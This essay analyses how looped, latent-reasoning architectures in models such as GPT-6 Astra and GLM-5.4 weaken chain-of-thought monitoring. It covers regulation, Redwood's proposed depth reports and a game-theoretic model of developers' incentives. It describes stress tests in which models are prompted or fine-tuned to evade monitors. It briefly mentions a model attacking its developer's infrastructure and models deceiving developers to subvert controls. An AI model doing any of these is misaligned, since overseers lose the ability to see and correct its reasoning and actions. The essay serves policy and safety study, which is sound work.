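A model labeled "unclear" may still be looped. For example, Alibaba released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model in early December, and Global Times reported the release without describing the architecture. Anyone can look for a loop in the code of a model with public weights, but outsiders depend on what companies say about closed models such as ByteDance's.

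Developers of the models with no described loop have still been redesigning their models to save memory and computation, but mostly without running layers more than once. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists several changes in Z.ai's smaller model, including a mix of 34 layers with an efficient form of attention developed at Moonshot AI and 11 with another form, partly from DeepSeek. The model also uses DeepSeek V4's method of carrying four streams of vectors through the layers. Raschka's summary of MiMo-V2.6 Pro mentions two established ways to make attention more efficient.

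A lack of monitoring does not appear to be enough to make a developer adopt latent reasoning. MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek have published no more about monitoring their models' reasoning than Z.ai has, but they have not adopted looping. They may need more time, or they may have decided that a loop wasn't worth the computation.

GLM-5.4 is also weak evidence that reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring deters other developers from adopting latent reasoning. A loop that repeats 28 layers once leaves the chain of thought in place, so even a company that relied heavily on monitoring might accept it, as OpenAI did by most accounts. The difference between developers with and without monitors would be clearer in much deeper loops, or in models that could finish long reasoning without writing it down. Z.ai has announced plans to increase depth, but it hasn't released such a model.

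### Twelve weeks between the announcements

The short gap between the Astra report and GLM-5.4 might suggest that Z.ai copied OpenAI. Z.ai would have had time to do so because it converted an existing model instead of pretraining a new one, and in its 30-billion-parameter test the loop added only about 10% to the training compute.

But Z.ai may have started work on looping before The Information's story. A member of its operations team said the company had been scaling up both its models and its looping approach over the past three months, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Three months before 23 November is late August, about a week before the story. That figure is too approximate to establish which came first, but scaling up an approach usually follows smaller experiments, so Z.ai's first trials may well have been earlier.

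Z.ai also had many other sources for the idea. The Astra report gave no recipe, but gates and a shared cache had already appeared in published work on looped models. In June, AIModels.fyi described a design close to what Z.ai later built, with a shared cache, a sliding window of recent tokens and a gate at each position. Research on a looped coding model had also given a practical reason to stop at two passes. According to HyperAI's summary, a second loop raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 43.0 to 64.4, while further loops brought diminishing returns. Loopie, which uses two loops, followed in July. Z.ai readily adopts methods that other laboratories have published, as it did with GLM-5.3-Flash.

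Z.ai probably drew its design from this open research. The Astra report may still have given it the confidence to use looping in a flagship model, because the report suggested that OpenAI had made looping work at full scale. The dates of Z.ai's experiments on 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models would help show whether it had committed to looping before September.

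## Rules and industry norms, and whom they reach

None of the main rules on advanced AI forbids latent reasoning, but they can raise the legal cost of switching to it (*L* in the switching inequality) by requiring a developer to report the change, justify it or open its models to outsiders. The increase depends on where the developer offers its models, how much computing power it used to train them and, for voluntary codes, whether it signed.

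### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to test their models, including adversarially, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention chains of thought. As the publication Obsolete points out, a company that makes its model less interpretable still has all these duties, but they become harder to meet.

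Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is much more specific:

| Part of the code | What a signatory does | Bearing on latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Gives independent evaluators free access to its most capable model and to the chains of thought, "if available" | A model that writes none has none to share |
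| Measure 5.1 | Chooses suitable safeguards, for example removing training data that might make chains of thought unfaithful | The examples are optional |
| Measure 7.1 | Describes the architecture in outline and how it differs from the company's other models | A loop should appear here |
| Measure 7.5 | Reports material changes, such as a novel architecture or a chain of thought that people find less legible | The nearest thing to a duty to report reduced monitorability |
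| Measure 10.1 | Keeps a detailed description of the architecture and provides it on request | The number of loops should appear here |
| Appendix 3.4 | Gives evaluators adequate access, including to activations and chains of thought where appropriate | Evaluators could still study the vectors |

Signatories send the Measure 7.5 information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time a model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days late, but an interim report still has to cover Measure 7.5. For their most capable models, signatories generally have to update the report at least every six months.

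The code's example of illegible reasoning fits GPT-6 Astra imperfectly. Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor mainly because there was less of it, and the UK's testers found what remained generally understandable. But the code's wider category, information relevant to judging whether safeguards work, could still apply, because OpenAI counts its monitors among its safeguards. Constantin noted in September that the code turns the 2025 position paper's request to report monitorability into a filing with the AI Office.

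OpenAI signed the code, so the Office should have such a report on Astra. The public may never see it, because EU law protects confidential information and the code calls for a published summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Office can also ask for the detailed description of the architecture and a record of the key decisions in OpenAI's risk assessment. If OpenAI treated the depth of Astra's loop as one of those decisions, the record could help show why OpenAI did not make the loop deeper.

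The code gives developers one modest reason to keep an existing architecture. A signatory can skip some of the work for a new model, including outside evaluation, by showing that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. But the signatory must not know of any architectural difference between the two that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, so a developer that adds a deep loop might lose this option.

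However, the code sets no minimum for monitorability. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model that meets them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. Two companies could both report that a model's reasoning had become less legible and mean different things. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices of definition visible without dictating them.

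### Signatures, open weights and computing power

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duties to report on architecture and legibility. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and no Chinese developer is on the list. Mistral and xAI have therefore accepted the reporting duties, though neither has published anything comparable to OpenAI's monitorability scores.

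A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But a non-signatory can choose how to show that it complies, and Article 55 doesn't require it to mention that its model's reasoning has become harder to read.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't automatically remove these duties either. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation requirements, but according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

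Z.ai's GLM-5.4 may be close to the line. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. For GLM-5, the model from which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, this gives

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

which is about two-thirds of the threshold. By the same rule, another 14 trillion tokens of training would take the total past it. Z.ai has trained the model further several times since, but hasn't said how much computing power it used. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is capable enough. If GLM-5.4 stays outside the class and has a qualifying licence, Z.ai would owe the EU very little information about the loop. The licence of GLM-5.3, which requires a security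 review from very large providers, might not qualify.

Where the code does mention monitoring chains of thought after release, it focuses on closed developers, giving the example of hidden chains of thought in models whose parameters the public can't download. The drafters presumably reasoned that outsiders can read an open model's reasoning for themselves. They can, but this leaves the monitoring to deployers, who may not do it.

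The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* interprets these requests as a sign of active enforcement.

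Chinese companies received some of the requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety, whereas Mondaq says the requests to a group of that size concerned copyright and training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer has had to answer questions about safety. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A month earlier, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

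### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. It also requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. They must report this only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's attorney general can seek penalties. The law doesn't require a readable chain of thought or restrict which architectures developers use.

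A developer that reads its models' reasoning will probably have more such deception to report than one that doesn't. California's SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times the estimated total for GLM-5. New York's RAISE Act follows much of SB 53's approach but gives developers less time to report an incident.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities enforce them. The rules cover prohibited content, training data and users' rights, among other things, but don't mention reasoning traces. They exclude research and internal use that isn't offered to the public, so they don't require a laboratory to monitor its own agents. A provider that displays its model's reasoning also has to watch for prohibited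 content there, which may give it a reason to grade the text.

Some Chinese developers have also made voluntary safety promises. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but two years later the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no full framework. The Seoul commitments don't mention chains of thought. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made domestic commitments that include testing their models for safety. Neither set of promises would obviously have prevented GLM-5.4's loop.

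### The Frontier Model Forum's norms

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of January 2026 addresses architecture directly. It recommends four norms:

1. Developers should build monitorability evaluations and, once standard ones exist, report the results in model cards "as appropriate".
2. All else equal, they should not train chains of thought to "look nice".
3. All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.
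4. They should treat monitorability as a key safety feature and use the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

The Forum illustrates the fourth norm with a developer that gives up a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much less legible. It doesn't discuss a large gain, which is the harder case. It also allows other considerations to override several of its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps and could make a model safer but its chain of thought less monitorable.

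So many qualifications make it hard to say what would count as a violation. OpenAI could argue that all else was not equal when it built Astra, because looping made the model better or cheaper and the staff expected little harm to monitoring. Obsolete describes avoiding such techniques as an industry taboo, and as one of the few areas where self-governance had largely worked, until OpenAI reportedly broke it. Researchers may have felt that it was a taboo, but the industry's written norm was a preference, and the Forum has no power to enforce it.

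Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. These six did not include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. The Forum declines to recommend public disclosure of chains of thought, because developers might sanitise reasoning that the public can read. Open-weight developers would find this recommendation hard to follow, because they can't keep a model's reasoning private once they publish its weights. They would have to resist the pressure to sanitise reasoning that the public can read.

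Developers' disclosures beyond these rules remain voluntary. Davies and Bearman hope that common reporting would give each company some assurance that its competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve monitorability, though their proposal focuses on American companies. They see Astra as a warning about the limits of reputational pressure. OpenAI's report of reduced monitorability drew heavy scrutiny, but the company released the model anyway. They recommend a deeper audit, either by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification organisation.

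### Agreements to preserve readable reasoning

Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to stop competition from eroding CoT monitoring: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice depends on the monitorability tax. Suppose, in invented units, that keeping a model's reasoning readable is worth 3 to its developer and 30 to everyone else. With a tax of 2, the developer would keep the reasoning readable without being required to. With a tax of 10, the developer would not do so voluntarily, but a law requiring it would benefit society. With a tax of 50, the law would do more harm than good.

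Nobody knows how large the tax is, so Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that should be worth taking whatever its size. Developers would improve their monitorability evaluations and publish the results. Governments would develop ways to verify compliance with possible future policies. Outside researchers would work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to keep the current ones fail.

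Governments have made some progress on testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the institute's pre-release tests to report that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. But testing the models it receives doesn't necessarily let a government confirm that a company has kept a promise about architecture. A company could sell a model that reasons in text while its own researchers use one that reasons in vectors. To rule that out, inspectors would also need to know about the company's internal models.

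Foreign developers are the other difficulty. A pact among American companies would not bind Z.ai, and an American law couldn't easily stop a developer abroad from training a looped model or a customer from downloading it. This suggests the need for an international agreement, the hardest of the three to reach. Uuk's October newsletter describes an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories and EU backing, for an international body to monitor AI safety. It also describes American opposition to international regulation. Even if countries created such a body, they would still have to agree that its work should cover model architecture.

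The research recommendation would be useful even if coordination failed, because better methods for reading vectors would help any developer that adopted them. Those methods would also make latent reasoning more attractive by reducing *R*, the cost of replacing the monitors.

### Verified reports of serial depth

Redwood Research published a narrower proposal on 10 September 2026, soon after the reports about Astra. It would let companies choose their architectures but make the consequences for monitoring more visible. The central part would work as follows:

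1. A company calculates the opaque serial depth of its near-frontier models. These are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, and include prototypes that never leave the company.
2. It publishes its method, with redactions if necessary, and applies the same method to open-weight models.
3. It reports the rough range of depths across its own models, ideally as multiples of an open-weight model's depth.
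4. An outside evaluator verifies the report. Interviews with employees could be enough, along with a way for employees to report false claims to the evaluator.

Under Redwood's plan, a company might report that its deepest model has 1.4 times the depth of GLM-5.2, and anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could then calculate that model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues wrote their definition of serial depth to support this kind of report. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's is similar, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, and no outside evaluator vouched for the comparison.

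The main difficulty is trade secrets. Redwood acknowledges that companies would have to share some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. A single multiple for depth reveals little, since it doesn't show whether the extra depth comes from loops or from more layers. Companies would probably object more to some of Redwood's other requests, which would give competitors useful information. Redwood wants to know roughly how much research computing power and how many researchers a company devotes to architectures that could enable much more latent reasoning, and whether its agents communicate through vectors or share parts of their caches.

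Verification by interview takes few resources and avoids showing the architecture to outsiders, but it depends on asking the right questions. An engineer might truthfully say that a model loops twice without mentioning that its cache carries the second pass's results into the next token, so that the depth of computation grows throughout a response. The evaluators due to work inside OpenAI, some of whom can see source code, would be more likely to notice this.

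For Redwood's other measure, no-CoT capability, a company would score its models' overall capability on an index, score them again without written reasoning, and compare how the two scores grow. Suppose overall capability has usually risen by two points for each point of no-CoT capability. If a new architecture raises the no-CoT score by four points but the overall score by only three, instead of the expected eight, it has disproportionately improved silent reasoning. The company wouldn't have to disclose the design. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it published its November study of how architecture affects no-CoT capability.

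The proposal also includes stress tests of whether monitors can catch a model pursuing a harmful side task. Testers would first simply instruct the model to avoid detection, then search for better prompts, and finally fine-tune it to evade the monitor, since a model that is only prompted might deliberately do badly. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers dangerous to monitorability, what evidence would change that view, and how it weighs performance against monitoring.

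Redwood's plan relies on companies agreeing to take part. Its six-month cutoff also means that a laboratory whose best model is nine months behind the frontier would have nothing to report. This limit is sensible because Redwood designed the plan to inform scientific debate about the frontier, but it would miss a developer that was the first to use very deep loops in a model slightly behind the leaders.

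### What published weights reveal

For open-weight models, outsiders can do much of this checking without a disclosure rule. To run a model, they need its weights and the code or specification for how its layers fit together. From these they can count the layers, see which ones repeat and what the cache stores, and trace what each pass receives from the previous token. They can then calculate the model's opaque serial depth and run monitorability tests on its chain of thought.

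This evidence is hard to fake. Anyone can read the published code to see whether it runs GLM-5.4's 28 repeated layers twice. If Z.ai published code that ran them only once, the model would probably perform much worse than advertised, and users would notice. When a closed developer describes its architecture, evaluators can check only what their access allows and must trust the company for the rest.

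This evidence can arrive late, though, as it has with GLM-5.4. The version behind a developer's API may also differ from the published one, for instance by looping more times. Weights don't show whether the developer graded the chain of thought in training, or anything about models that remain inside the company.

Governments could also make such releases rarer. Zhang Ying (2026) warns in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that Chinese developers seeking to enter the European market may face Chinese restrictions on exporting frontier weights. She also notes that Chinese developers have not joined a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. If those developers stopped publishing weights and continued to avoid voluntary codes, outsiders would lose their best means of checking how the models reason.

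## How one developer's choice changes the others' incentives

The switching inequality treats each developer as if it decided alone. But when a rival switches, a developer may lose customers to it, learn from its work, and face less criticism for switching too. *Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares recurrent depth to a knob that OpenAI may have turned only slightly, but that competition could push companies to keep turning.

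### Two developers with different losses

Let *g* be the gross gain from deep latent reasoning, meaning the value of the extra capability plus the saving in running costs. Let *K* be the engineering cost and *C* the sum of the other costs (*M* + *R* + *L* + *U*). A developer that ignores its rivals adopts when

*g* > *K* + *C*

This is the earlier inequality with the engineering cost moved to the right. If a rival has already adopted, staying with text costs the developer some fraction *p* of the gain in lost business. The engineering cost falls by *k*, because there is now an example to copy, and the reputational cost falls by *n*. The developer then adopts when

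(1 + *p*) *g* > (*K* − *k*) + (*C* − *n*)

These numbers are illustrative. As before, other costs, excluding *U*, are 17 for the heavy monitor and 3 for the light monitor. Engineering costs 5 for the first developer to adopt and 2 for the second. Let *p* be 0.5, and suppose that going second lowers the reputational cost by 2 for the heavy monitor and 1 for the light monitor. The heavy monitor then adopts alone if the gain exceeds 5 + 17 = 22, but follows a rival if the gain exceeds (2 + 15) / 1.5 ≈ 11.3.

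The light monitor may also lack the researchers and computing power to develop the method. Suppose engineering would cost it 25 if it worked alone and 5 if it had an example to copy. These costs give the last row of the table.

| Developer | Gain needed to adopt alone | Gain needed to adopt after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy monitor | 22 | 11.3 |
| Light monitor that can develop the method | 8 | 2.7 |
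| Light monitor that needs an example | 28 | 4.7 |

At a gain of 15, a light monitor that can develop the method itself adopts it first, and the heavy monitor follows. The heavy monitor ends up with 15 − 17 = −2, which is worse than if neither had switched but better than the −7.5 it would get by staying with text. If the light monitor needs an example to follow, neither developer switches. The light monitor's attitude to monitoring is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from its engineering ability.

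The example assumes that a developer loses more business by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. This is plausible if rivals soon copy a leader, while a developer that refuses to switch stays behind until it does. If the gain from moving first were as large as the loss from falling behind, the threshold for adopting alone would drop to 22 / 1.5 ≈ 14.7 for the developer that relies heavily on monitoring, so at 15 it would switch even if no other developer had.

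If both developers are heavy monitors and the gain is still 15, neither would go first, but each would follow the other. A mistaken belief that the other had already gone first could therefore be enough to start a race. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, said that a race to the bottom caused by a false belief that OpenAI used neuralese would be "incredibly stupid". Joining such a race could still be a rational response to bad information. This is a good reason for outside verification of architectures, which the policy analyst Dean Ball called for after watching people argue about Astra on social media with almost no reliable facts.

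Carroll also wrote that it should be in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. In the example, an agreement would benefit two heavy monitors, which both do better if neither switches, but not the light monitor that can develop the method, which gains 15 − 8 = 7 by switching. It would join only if it came to value monitoring more, or if customers or governments penalized it for refusing.

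These thresholds apply to deep loops or full latent reasoning. Even a developer that relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring loses little of it by adopting a small loop, so OpenAI could adopt one first without contradicting the model.

### "Followers will switch anyway"

If followers will adopt latent reasoning regardless, a leader that holds back may lose business and achieve nothing. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin accepted part of this premise in September when he warned about the technique. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, he wrote that other companies would probably find it soon and might not put monitorability ahead of efficiency.

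People make the same argument about slowing AI down in general. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted.

Even if OpenAI had left the loop out of Astra, other developers would probably have been selling models with small loops by the end of 2026. ByteDance and IQuest Research had released smaller looped models before anyone reported on Astra's architecture. In November, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, announced Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 three days later, and Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI models, noted that it was the second looped transformer he had seen mentioned within a week.

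There is much less evidence that followers are about to adopt deep loops. Several followers that have published little about monitoring, such as MiniMax and DeepSeek, haven't described even a small loop in their flagship models.

A leader can also benefit from keeping readable reasoning after its rivals have switched. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls readable reasoning both a private good and a public one. A company that keeps it can still read what its own agents are planning, whatever other companies do. In the example, at a gain of 10, the light monitor that can develop the method switches. The heavy monitor then loses 5 if it stays with text and 7 if it follows, so it should stay. But Mowshowitz expects companies to give up too much monitorability by default, because each counts only its own benefit.

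A developer that does little chain-of-thought monitoring may come to lose more by switching to latent reasoning. Carroll expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, since the damage from a given amount of misalignment grows with capability. Mowshowitz thinks it will become one for irresponsible developers too, because nobody wants to use an unreliable system that they can't monitor. M4's attack on MiniMax's own infrastructure during development gives some support to this view. However, a developer may discover the problem only after it has switched, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that the bottleneck might come too late to prevent serious harm.

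Jakub Pachocki doesn't think OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling is enough without "broader interventions", but he says that companies can choose which abilities to develop. For example, OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but gives this a lower priority than automating alignment research. If companies can postpone one gain in capability, they can in principle do the same with deep loops. However, OpenAI postponed the mathematics to pursue something it wanted more urgently, which is different from giving up a gain for the sake of monitoring.

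### "Followers wait for leaders"

Many critics of Astra feared the example it would set more than its use of recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several safety experts expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. According to an article in Mint, Sam Altman had "fired the starting gun on a more dangerous race". If other developers wait for a leading company to go first, that company can delay the technique's spread by holding back.

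A leader that holds off on latent reasoning can delay its followers only until they develop their own methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower needs 3 months to copy the leader's method and 18 months to develop its own. If the leader switches today, the follower switches in month 3. If the leader waits a year, the follower switches in month 15. If the leader waits three years, the follower switches in month 18 using its own method. The leader's first year of waiting delays the follower by a year, but the next two years add only three months.

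By September, followers probably needed almost no time to develop a method for small loops. Researchers had already published designs much like Z.ai's, and Z.ai seems to have been scaling up its looping before the Astra story. OpenAI's restraint might have delayed GLM-5.4 by a few weeks, or not at all.

Restraint could delay deep loops for longer, because there is no public recipe for making them work at full scale, and finding one would take many large experiments. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and argues that Chinese developers keep up only with American help. A follower with so much less computing power has good reason to let someone else test expensive ideas first. But a shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to be inventive. 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with doing unusually well on fewer chips, and Z.ai avoided the cost of a new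 pretraining run by adding its loop to a finished model.

A leader can also delay followers by disclosing less, which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI favours. This conflicts with requests for more openness about architecture, but the conflict is smaller if a company only has to report its model's depth. A rival that knows Astra is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to work out how to keep a looped model stable during training.

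### "A leader proves the method and weakens the norm"

A leader's adoption can encourage others by showing that the method works and by making it more acceptable. In the example, having something to copy lowers the threshold of the light monitor that needs an example from 28 to 8, before any competitive pressure. Milder criticism lowers it only to 27, because that developer had little reputation for monitoring to lose. The heavy monitor's threshold falls from 22 to 19 with an example to copy and to 20 with milder criticism. A weaker norm therefore matters mainly to companies that felt bound by it.

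The timing of the November announcements fits the idea that Astra gave others confidence. Thinking Machines announced its looped model about 11 weeks after The Information's story, and Z.ai followed at about 12 weeks. But the timing also fits two companies working independently from the same open research, including the Loopie paper in July. The short gap doesn't rule out copying by Thinking Machines, because it called its model "Mini", and a small model takes less time to build.

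Astra can't have proved much to a competitor about the benefit of looping, since OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an unlooped version. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that GLM-5.4 adds only a little evidence. A third developer deciding whether to add a loop would learn more from independent tests of GLM-5.4 than from either company's announcement.

The norm seems to have changed. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist felt he had to answer criticism within about four hours. In November, two companies presented loops as a selling point. In the passages Willison quotes, Thinking Machines says its loop helps the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens, and Z.ai says its loop makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Neither company mentions monitoring in those passages. Z.ai may never have felt bound by the norm, but Thinking Machines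 was at least close to the people who set it, since John Schulman listed the company as his affiliation when he endorsed the 2025 position paper.

The change may be partly a correction. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that Anthropic could build an equally deep model out of ordinary layers without objection. A rule against recurrence would allow that model but forbid a shallower looped one. By this reasoning, outsiders should judge developers on the depth of their models, and were right to relax once they heard Pachocki's figure.

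But a norm about depth needs a fixed reference point, such as GPT-4, with which Pachocki compared Astra. If every company instead allowed itself twice the depth of the deepest model already on sale, three such steps would multiply the depth by eight, and each company could still call its own change modest. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, predicted something like this in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He expected OpenAI to keep increasing depth because there is no clear place to stop. Mowshowitz likewise doubts that low depth will be stable if high depth works better.

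Developers that adopt latent reasoning may also find it hard to go back. The researcher Alex Mallen argued that large groups of agents might come to communicate in vectors because it is more efficient, and that AI companies would then have to give up a great deal to return to models that think in natural language. If he is right, delaying the first deep loops is worth more than the same delay later, because the industry could still change course.

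### "Technical limits bind everyone"

The effect of deep loops on monitoring may matter little if the loops don't work well enough. Loops compete with written tokens for computing power, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to loop without limit. *The Specter Of Neuralese* reports estimates by an AI model, Fable, that doubling depth by looping was worth 0.03 of a model generation, compared with 0.25 for doubling it with real layers. These are only an AI's guesses, but they are consistent with the experiments in which extra parameters beat extra loops.

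Technical limits are, for now, the best explanation for why nobody has adopted deep loops in a large model. Most looped models announced since Huginn run their layers only two to four times, although their developers have very different records on monitoring. If concern for monitoring were the main restraint, the developers that have disclosed no monitoring should have run theirs many more times.

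In the two-developer model, this means the gain from deep loops is still below 8. At that level, even the light monitor that can develop the method won't adopt it alone, so differences in how much developers depend on monitoring have no effect. They start to matter as the gain rises. If the gain doubled every year, it would take about 18 months to go from 8, where the light monitor switches, to 22, where the heavy monitor would switch alone. But the heavy monitor follows its rival at 11.3, which the gain would reach after 6 months. With these invented numbers, competition removes two-thirds of the delay that monitoring would otherwise cause.

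It is unclear how long the technical limits will last, though Z.ai already plans a deeper model. If a developer found a way to train deep loops cheaply, every developer that could copy the method would gain more from latent reasoning. The decision to adopt it would then depend much more on what each company would lose by doing so.

### What distillation does to the incentive

A follower that trains on a stronger model's written reasoning gets a model that also reasons in text. The follower would have to translate those traces or train differently to use them for a model that reasons in vectors. Plentiful readable traces therefore add to *U* for followers and make switching to latent reasoning less attractive.

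If leading developers' models wrote out less of their reasoning, followers would have less of it to learn from. The loss from closed models would be limited, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide their models' raw reasoning. Followers can still learn from these models' answers, reasoning summaries and any reasoning in their visible output. They can also use reasoning from open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and nobody can withdraw the traces those models have already produced.

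For distillation, a switch to latent reasoning by a leading open-weight developer might matter more than one by OpenAI, because anyone who can run a model such as GLM-5.4 can collect all of its reasoning and train a smaller model on it. Инк reports that Z.ai's loop saves 10% to 14% of reasoning tokens on some benchmarks. At 12%, a solution that used to take 10,000 tokens takes 8,800, so a smaller model without a loop would have to do about 1.14 times as much reasoning per token to follow it. The smaller model loses nothing if the missing tokens were padding, but if they were real steps, it has to guess them, learn to do them without writing them out, or perform worse.

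This could lead more developers to adopt looping. A student that learns poorly from compressed traces would gain more from extra depth than one that learned from fuller traces, so its developer would have more reason to add a loop. No one appears to have tested this. A simple experiment would be to train looped and unlooped students on traces from looped and unlooped teachers, and check whether looping helps the student more when the teacher is looped.

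Followers that lost access to teacher models with readable reasoning could also go back to reinforcement learning on answers, which was enough to teach R1-Zero to reason. Their models would probably still write out their reasoning, but it might be harder to read, as R1-Zero's was.

The risk of distillation gives leading developers of closed models the opposite incentive. Competitors can't copy reasoning that a model never writes out, so latent reasoning offers some protection. It adds little while these developers already hide their models' reasoning traces, but it would add more if competitors found ways to extract the hidden traces.

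### What depends on who switches first

If followers switch to deep latent reasoning before leaders do, the first models that can't be monitored through their CoT will probably be less capable than the leaders' models. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. That lag would give leaders some time to study the new models while their own models' reasoning was still readable. But less capable models can still be dangerous. 80,000 Hours also expects that within months China will match Claude Mythos, which raised national security concerns.

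A leader's switch to latent reasoning would also reach more people at once than a follower's. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. These figures leave out agents working inside AI companies, where a leader's unmonitored model could do serious damage before the public used it. They also leave out copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models openly, so a follower with a modest number of chatbot users may have many more indirect ones, and it can't recall the model if something goes wrong.

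Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model themselves. With a closed latent-reasoning model, anyone investigating an incident like the Hugging Face attack would depend on the company even for access to the activations.

The worst case for oversight would be a capable, widely used model that reasons mostly in vectors and whose weights are not public. A trailing developer can produce such a model as easily as a leading one, since it can sell access through an API while withholding the weights, as Z.ai initially did with GLM-5.4.

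An early open-weight release would also help researchers develop monitors for deep loops, though better monitors could encourage other developers to switch. If the work lowered the heavy monitor's replacement cost *R* from 6 to 2, its threshold for adopting alone would fall from 22 to 18. That would be a less worrying reason to switch than competition, provided the new monitors worked as well on the developer's own model as on the published one.
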